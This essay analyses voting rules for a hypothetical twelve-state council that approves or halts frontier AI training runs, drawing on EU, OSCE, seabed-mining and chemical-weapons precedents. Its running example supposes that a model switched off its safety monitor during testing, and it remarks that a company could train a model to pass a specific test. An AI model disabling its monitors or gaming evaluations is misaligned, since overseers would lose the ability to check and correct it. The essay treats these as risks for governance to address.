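A published declaration stays on the record. A's own regulator could use it to ask the company harder questions, and opposition politicians there could quote it. If the new model later disabled a hospital's computers, the company could not claim that nobody had warned it. When Orbán walked out of the summit in 2023, he left no such document. The record is most useful if trouble comes in stages and people have time to learn from the first accident, but it is of very little use if the first serious failure is a permanent loss of control.

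When a state abstains, its safety objection is lost unless the state says what it thinks will go wrong. The EU's declarations are not encouraging, since Hungary gave no reason in its 2023 declaration.

Defenders of a softer rule can also argue that states would make fewer safety claims just to gain leverage. A government that wants something from A has an obvious motive to call the run dangerous if it can veto the run. The claim gives it less leverage if the other states can reply that it is free to abstain.

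The rule deters states from vetoing to extract concessions by increasing *k*, the amount a state loses by vetoing, but this also deters sincere objectors. Once *k* is 8, a state that hoped to extract a concession worth 6 will not veto, and neither will a state that fears a loss of 6. To treat them differently, the council would have to examine their reasons.

### Making the reasons count

The easiest remedy is to require every abstaining state to publish its reasons. The EU has considered this for approvals of products such as pesticides and genetically modified crops. In a 2017 proposal, the European Commission complained that governments failed to reach a qualified majority because some abstained or stayed away. An amendment by Angelika Mlinar, a member of the European Parliament, would have required the EU to publish each government's vote with a justification, including for abstentions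 (Parltrack's *6 Amendments of Angelika MLINAR related to 2017/0035(COD)*).

With AI, a state that published all its reasons for objecting could expose an intelligence source or show hackers a weakness they could exploit, and Bouton notes that sharing classified information may be illegal. The state could instead publish a summary and give the details to the other governments in confidence. It could still write something as vague as Austria's declaration on weapons for Ukraine, unless somebody had the power to reject inadequate reasons. Nobody has that power under the EU's brake on majority voting.

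The council could go further and require its technical staff to answer each objection in writing before the vote. The staff would have to address the specific claim, for instance by repeating the test in which the model switched off its monitor.

*Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a similar procedure by which AI programs agree on a proposal. An objection counts only if it names a concrete, checkable problem, and the objecting program must eventually either withdraw it or acknowledge a documented rebuttal. If the programs don't agree within a fixed number of rounds, the proposal fails.

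That last requirement would restore the veto in a council of states, since state I could refuse to acknowledge any rebuttal. If the council accepted any written answer, A's friends among the staff could dismiss the objection in a paragraph. The council could instead let an independent panel decide whether the answer is good enough, which would move much of the decision from governments to experts.

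*Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) gives some idea of what testing objections might achieve by simulating several parties voting on corrections to a shared AI model. Under unanimity, with unreliable data, a mistaken party vetoed the correct fix in 32 of 200 trials. When a veto stood only if an independent tester had rechecked the disputed cases, the conflicts went away. But the tester had the true answers, which nobody has for a model that does not exist yet. A panel could therefore check what the company says about its current model but would have to use judgement about the next one.

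The work would also take time, perhaps several weeks for each objection. Because A has a large company and many experts, it could write convincing answers more easily than state I could write convincing objections.

### Giving safety abstentions more weight

The council could also set the limit lower for abstentions on safety grounds. If a quarter of the states with a quarter of the population were enough, states C, E and I would just reach the limit and the run would stop. If the council dropped the population test, a limit of two states would let any two stop the run, and a limit of one would make any such abstention a veto.

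A would resist a low limit on scale-up approvals, because C, E and I could call its run unsafe until it gave them access to the model. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns of a similar risk if states vote on rules built into AI chips, since they could collude against a leading developer, for instance to force it to share its technology. The paper predicts that every major state would demand enough votes to block new rules alone.

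In 2017 the European Commission took the opposite approach, proposing to count only votes for and against at the last stage of product approvals so that governments would abstain less (Wired-Gov's *Comitology*). Greenpeace objected in *Commission revises EU decision making rules in move to avoid blame* that approvals could then pass with only a few countries in favour. On the council of twelve, the change would force doubtful states to take a side, but a state unwilling to veto would have no way to count against the training run.

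### Reopening the approval

An approval could also include conditions for reopening it. In 2016 EU governments failed to agree on the weedkiller glyphosate, and the Commission extended the chemical's approval only until the EU's chemicals agency gave an opinion, as EUbusiness reported. This approach suits training runs better, because a company can stop a run partway and test the model. The council could approve the run in A up to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, then require tests before the company continued to 5 × 10²⁶. States C, E and I would say in advance which results should halt it.

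The default matters again at the checkpoint. If the approval lapses unless all twelve states renew it, state I gets a second chance to veto, with better evidence than it had the first time. If the approval continues unless all twelve revoke it, state A can protect its company's training run by itself.

A lapse would be expensive for the company, which would have paid for half a model and might have thousands of idle chips. Any state that wanted a concession from A would therefore have reason to wait for that moment. The council could reduce this risk by letting technical staff decide whether the agreed warning sign has appeared. But the company would then have a strong incentive to train its model to pass that specific test, and a danger that nobody had listed would not reopen the decision.

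### A right to demand an inspection

Under the OSCE's Moscow Mechanism, a state with five supporters can send investigators to another member without its consent. Similarly, a council of twelve could let any three states demand an inspection of an approved training run. States C, E and I could then abstain and still find out whether the company had repaired its monitoring. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires consensus for surprise inspections, which wouldn't help these three states because any other member could block their request.

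Governments have refused to cooperate with the Moscow Mechanism, and A might refuse too. But A wants the council's approval for its training run. If that approval lapsed whenever A turned inspectors away, A would lose the run by refusing.

Inspections have drawbacks even when everyone cooperates. Scher and colleagues accept that verification may leak sensitive information, and B would want to know how its competitor trains models. States could also demand inspections just to slow a training run, so the council might allow each group only one or two per run. Inspectors can establish what the company has done but may not be able to tell whether a larger model will be safe.

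This remedy still seems the best trade-off. It gives the objectors new evidence without giving them a veto, and it gives a state with a sincere objection something to do after it abstains. It works best with a checkpoint, because otherwise the run would continue even if the inspectors found something alarming.

### Would every grievance become a safety objection?

If safety abstentions counted for more than others, governments would be tempted to label other grievances as safety objections. A state angry about tariffs could find a safety concern in almost any evaluation report. OSCE members have stretched their interpretative statements in a similar way. Richard Müller found that they often used them to try to change what the council had just agreed.

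The council could ask each objecting state to say in advance what evidence would satisfy it. A state using its objection to bargain would then have to drop it once A produced the evidence, even if it had won no concession. The council could also hold states to their own standards. If B abstained on safety grounds to delay a competitor, then applied for a similar run with the same safeguards, the other states could cite B's declaration against it.

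These tests would catch crude pretexts, but not a government that exaggerated a real but minor flaw, since the other governments might honestly disagree about how serious it was.

They would also be hard on some sincere governments. A government that doubted current safety methods, as the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute do, might have to answer that no test available today would satisfy it. A state holding out for a concession would also find that answer convenient, and the council would have no quick way to tell the two kinds of state apart.

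## Whether an AI agreement could decide without one state's consent

If the council of twelve cannot tell a sincere objection from a bargaining move, its members may want a way to go ahead without the difficult state. Under consensus-minus-one, eleven states would decide and the twelfth could not stop them. The OSCE rule picks out the twelfth by its conduct, as a state in "clear, gross and uncorrected" violation of its commitments. On an AI council, the others might want to leave out any of three states:

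- a state that has broken the agreement, for example by letting a company secretly train a model above the limit
- the state whose company is applying for approval (A, in the example)
- a state that objects to the run on safety grounds (such as I)

### Approving a run and halting one

The effect of deciding without one state's consent depends on the decision. It makes larger runs easier to approve if all twelve states would otherwise have to agree before a run starts, and it makes approved runs easier to stop if all twelve would otherwise have to agree to stop them. The table assumes that both decisions require unanimity.

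| State left out | Vote to approve a run | Vote to halt a run |
|---|---|---|
| A state that has broken the agreement | The others can approve runs over its objection | The others can stop its runs |
| The applicant's state | Nothing changes, because it would vote yes | It can no longer protect its company's run |
| A state with a safety objection | The run goes ahead despite the objection | Nothing changes, because it would vote to halt |

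Unless a halt mainly helps a reckless developer outside the agreement, the case for removing a veto is much stronger for halts than for approvals. A run that the council approved by mistake may be impossible to undo, while a company that loses time and money to a mistaken halt can still restart its run.

Existing designs often still let a state veto an order to halt training. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions, and this seems to include orders to pause a training run. If so, the American government could cancel a pause in an American company's run.

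The original 1982 text of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea has a similar gap. The council that oversees deep-sea mining can suspend operations in an emergency by a three-quarters majority, but the suspension lapses after 30 days unless the council confirms it by consensus. A council member that sponsored the mining company could therefore end the suspension by objecting.

### A state that has broken the agreement

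Suppose inspectors discover that A let its company do a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP without applying for approval. This case is the closest match to the OSCE rule. The argument for leaving A out of the decision is that a government should not be able to veto the consequences of its own cheating. Under the MIRI draft it probably could, because the Executive Council's consensus rule seems to cover a finding that a member has violated the treaty. An accused council member could also block the extra monitoring, the surrender of hardware or the call for sanctions that might follow.

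Under Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union, the other governments can suspend the voting rights of a member that seriously and persistently breaches the EU's values. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called this procedure the EU's best tool against such members because the accused state cannot block it, and suggested that governments less committed to disruption might back down if they saw Hungary punished.

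Deterrence would matter even more for AI, since punishment after a secret run may come too late. But the EU offers little evidence that such a procedure deters anyone. According to European Movement Ireland's *Just the Facts Article 7 and Hungary's voting rights in the EU*, EU institutions have triggered Article 7 twice, against Poland in 2017 and Hungary in 2018. Hungary was still vetoing decisions in 2026.

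The case against the rule is that it may add little. The OSCE version covers only political steps outside the accused state's territory. For AI, the obvious equivalents are condemning A, refusing to sell it chips and keeping its company's models out of other markets. Governments can do all of that under their own laws, without the council. A council decision would carry more weight and could bind a chip supplier that would rather keep selling, but it would not give anyone access to A's data centres.

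#### Deciding that a breach is clear, gross and uncorrected

Whether a breach is clear may depend on technical definitions. The MIRI draft counts a run's operations in two ways and uses the higher figure, so a company that used only the method that gives the lower figure could break the limit while reporting that it had not. The draft also sets a lower limit for further training of models that existed before the treaty. Lawyers could argue for months about where one run ends and another begins.

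Secrecy is a harder problem, because the only evidence against A might be intercepted messages that B's intelligence service will not show to anyone else. B's company also competes with A's, so the other ten governments would be foolish to take away A's vote on B's word. They could instead treat the intelligence as grounds for an inspection and vote only on what the inspectors found. Nuclear inspections provide a precedent. Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency asked for a special inspection in North Korea after receiving intelligence about undeclared plutonium.

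It is also unclear how a state could correct an illegal training run. A's company could delete the model in front of inspectors, but nobody could be sure that it had kept no copy, and its engineers would remember what they had learned. If deletion were enough to recover its vote, a state could cheat and still benefit from what it learned. If nothing were enough, a state that had broken the rules would have no reason to cooperate. The agreement would have to define correction in advance, perhaps as handing over the training records and passing a year of inspections.

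A court could judge the breach, rather than governments as at the OSCE. Under the law of the sea convention, members cannot suspend a state for gross and persistent violations until a special court, the Seabed Disputes Chamber, has found that it committed them. A court is harder to accuse of political motives, but it might take longer to rule than the training run takes to finish.

The convention has a cruder rule that works without a court. A state that owes two full years of contributions loses its vote, although the other members can restore it if the state fell behind for reasons beyond its control. A refusal to admit inspectors is almost as easy to establish as a failure to pay. An AI agreement could provide that a state which keeps inspectors out for more than, say, two days loses its vote on whether to halt the training run they came to inspect. This rule would not catch a secret run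 at a site nobody suspected.

#### Accusing a state to silence it

A rule against cheats would also give state A a way to remove state I's objection. The MIRI draft requires monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A university in I could easily own an undeclared one. If a state lost all its votes for a breach, A could present this omission as a gross violation and try to have the other states approve the run without I.

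The best protection is to limit what the accused state loses. If state I lost only its vote on how to respond to the undeclared cluster, the accusation would not help state A get its training run approved. The agreement could also discourage false accusations. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the executive council reviews whether a state abused its right to demand an inspection and, if so, considers making it pay some of the cost.

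### The state whose company is applying

A's government has an interest in its company's application, so by voting it would be judging its own case. The UN's rule that a party to a dispute must abstain addresses the same concern. But if approval has to be unanimous, excluding A from the vote would not change the result, because A would vote yes and the other eleven must agree anyway.

Exclusion matters more under other voting rules. If A held 52% of the votes, excluding it would take it from deciding alone to having no vote. Under a one-third limit like the EU's, exclusion has a smaller effect but could still decide the result. Without A, the remaining eleven states have 76% of the original population. If C, E and I abstain, they still fall just short of the limit, because they hold 25 of those 76 points and are only three states when four are needed. But a fourth abstention by any other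 state, even tiny L, would now stop the run. With A included, the fourth state had to be A, B or D.

It is hard to decide which other states have an interest. B's company plans to apply next, so B may approve a risky run to set a precedent, or oppose a safe one to delay a competitor. E might sell components for the run. Excluding every interested state would leave the decision to the states with the least expertise, so it is probably better to exclude only the applicant's state. A should still keep its seat, because the others will need to question it about the model.

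Excluding the applicant can also make very little difference if approval is the default. Under the 1982 seabed rules, when a technical commission recommended a mining plan, the plan went ahead unless the council rejected it by consensus, not counting the state that sponsored it. (A United Nations agreement of 1994 takes precedence over these rules wherever the two conflict.) Under such a rule on the council of twelve, B or any of the other seven states in favour could block the rejection of A's application, though A itself could not.

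The seabed rules did require closer examination of objections than constructive abstention does. An objecting state had 14 days to allege, in writing, a specific failure to meet the requirements. A conciliation committee of up to nine council members then had 14 days to find a solution. If it could not, it had to report the grounds for the opposition, so State I would at least have had its reasons examined before losing.

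Excluding the applicant's state from the decision is most useful once the run has started. If the others see the model switch off its monitoring again, A should not be able to keep the run going by itself. A would still have some protection, because B could not halt the run without persuading other states. A would also benefit because B could not keep its own company's runs going by itself either.

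### The state that objects

There is a respectable case for the third possibility, which is for the other states to approve a run over one government's safety objection. That government may be wrong, or may be using safety to extract a concession. Even if eleven governments and the council's technical staff have examined its evidence and found it unconvincing, a veto lets it block the run. The delay could also be dangerous if it helped a less careful developer.

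But consensus-minus-one does not support such an override. Yugoslavia lost its veto because the other states held that it had broken its commitments, whereas a state that thinks a run is unsafe has broken none. If the council is there to prevent dangerous runs, an objector may be doing what it joined to do. Letting eleven states overrule the twelfth means that approval takes eleven votes out of twelve. States may reasonably choose that rule, but they should defend it as a majority rule, not as a punishment for the objector.

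Consensus-minus-one would not be enough in the example, because C, E and I all object. The council would need consensus-minus-three, and a rule that loose would let A's company proceed even though a quarter of the members thought the training run too dangerous.

A state can occasionally breach a commitment by objecting. When Hungary blocked the loan to Ukraine in 2026, it went back on a promise not to stop the others. If state I had formally agreed to accept a training run that passed a certain test, and then blocked a passing run over tariffs, the others could fairly hold it to its promise. If it instead had new evidence that the test was unreliable, it should be free to change its mind. The agreement would need to include this exception, or states would be reluctant to promise anything.

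### When the accused state has an ally

Consensus-minus-one fails if any of the other eleven states protects the accused, and B has good reason to protect A, because B's own company might need the same protection later. The OSCE has the same problem with Russia and Belarus. Removing Belarus as well might not solve it, because, as *The OSCE and the War in Ukraine*, by the Polish research institute PISM, warns, trying to do so could draw vetoes from Central Asian states.

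EU lawyers have looked for a way round this. Poland and Hungary could have shielded each other while both faced Article 7 proceedings. Painot, in *The use of Article 7 as a protection tool*, describes an answer based on the doctrine that a legal text should be read in the way that gives it effect. Neither state's vote would then count in the other's case. On an AI council, this would help if A and B had both broken the limit, but not if B were merely friendly. A could also abuse the principle by accusing everyone who defended state I.

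It would be simpler not to require all the others to agree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the eleven has a 95% chance of supporting a justified halt and that they decide independently. All eleven would agree only about 57% of the time, whereas at least nine would agree about 98% of the time. Real governments influence one another, so the true figures would differ, but unanimity among eleven is clearly hard to reach, even with the accused state excluded.

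EU leaders must agree unanimously that a breach has occurred before ministers can impose sanctions by qualified majority, according to European Movement Ireland. An AI council might do better to let inspectors or a court decide whether there was a breach, and require nine of the eleven governments to agree on the consequences. State A could then continue its training run only if at least three other states supported it.

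### A state the agreement cannot do without

The argument changes if A is the United States or China. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. They think that if both countries paused without wider enforcement, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. If either country left the agreement, the other would therefore have little reason to stay.

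Friesendorf and Wolff (2022) point out in *Options for dealing with Russia in the OSCE* that Yugoslavia was weak and had no strong allies. They thought Russia might walk out if the others tried the same thing with it, and that several of its allies might follow, leaving only a rump organisation. Crisis Group also expected Russia to withdraw if it were suspended.

The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, expelled Russia in 2022, according to Just Security's *When Authoritarians Undermine Multilateral Institutions*. It could still protect people in its other member states. But an AI agreement that lost the United States would not protect even the states that stayed, because a dangerous American model could harm them all.

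The MIRI draft tries to deter withdrawal, partly by leaving a state that quits exposed to military action if it tries to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that this is hard in practice. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite UN sanctions, and the United States or China would be far harder to coerce.

Consensus-minus-one would be even stranger on the draft's own council, which would start with only two members. Leaving out the accused state would let its main rival decide alone. An American government would surely not let China alone find it in breach and order it to give up hardware. The rule needs a council with enough other members that no single rival controls the result.

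Scher and colleagues mention technical alternatives that their draft leaves out. The United States and China could build switches into their chip clusters that let each permanently shut down the other's, or new chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. With such chips, the other countries could halt A's run by withholding approval, without A's consent at the time. But A would have to consent when it installed the chips, and it would worry about a rival switching off computers that its hospitals or army relied on.

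### Losing one vote or losing the seat

The others could exclude A from a single vote or suspend it from the council. Suspension sounds like a stronger response to a serious breach, and on paper A would still have to respect the limit and admit inspectors. Under Article 7, a suspended EU member likewise remains bound by its obligations, according to the Council of the EU's *Article 7 procedures*.

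In practice, suspension may make A less willing to let them in. Yugoslavia's suspension was one reason the CSCE lost its missions there. A state can also refuse to cooperate while keeping its seat. In 2022, 45 OSCE states sent experts to investigate the war in Ukraine, and Russia would not work with them.

Those experts still produced a highly critical report, because the attacker does not control much of the evidence of a war. Most evidence about a training run, however, is inside the data centre. Satellites may show that a building uses a lot of power, but they cannot show whether a model is evading its monitors. An AI council would therefore depend even more than the OSCE on the accused state granting access.

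This is a good reason to leave A with something to lose. The MIRI draft lets countries keep using their AI chips as long as they accept supervision, which its drafters regard as an incentive to join. If A lost only one vote, it could still use its chips, apply for new runs and vote on B's runs. It would risk all of that by turning inspectors away, whereas a suspended state whose applications had no chance of approval would risk much less.

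If A keeps its other votes, it could retaliate by blocking the council's budget or B's next run. Blocking the run would not make anyone less safe unless it drove B out of the agreement, but blocking the budget could stop inspections. The agreement could address this by automatically continuing the previous year's funding.

### Where the rule could work

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state cannot veto an inspection of itself. Any member can demand an inspection of another, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither of the two states takes part in the vote. Under this rule, nine of the remaining ten states on the council of twelve would have to vote against an inspection to prevent it.

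The inspected state can shield unrelated secrets and propose alternatives to full access, and the inspectors' report records how well it cooperated. The MIRI draft, by contrast, requires the inspected state to approve the inspectors, so an accused government could try to delay an inspection by rejecting inspectors, even after the council had agreed.

A vote to halt a run could work in much the same way. The inspectors would first have to report a breach, or a warning sign the council had agreed on when it approved the run. A would present its case, and then nine of the other eleven could order a halt. The order would stay in force until inspectors confirmed that the company had fixed the problem, so A could not end it by withholding its vote after 30 days. A would keep its vote on everything else, including its right to object to B's runs.

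After a breach, nine of the eleven could also require members to stop selling chips to A. This use is the closest to the OSCE's original rule, since it applies outside A's territory and does not need A's help. It would work slowly, because A could keep using the chips it already had.

None of this would let the council approve a run over a safety objection, and it would apply only to states that had accepted it in advance. States A and B might accept it because each would like to be able to stop the other, but they would probably insist on a high threshold and a narrow list of warning signs. States C, E and I would want a low threshold and a broad list. The states would have to settle this before anyone applied for a run.
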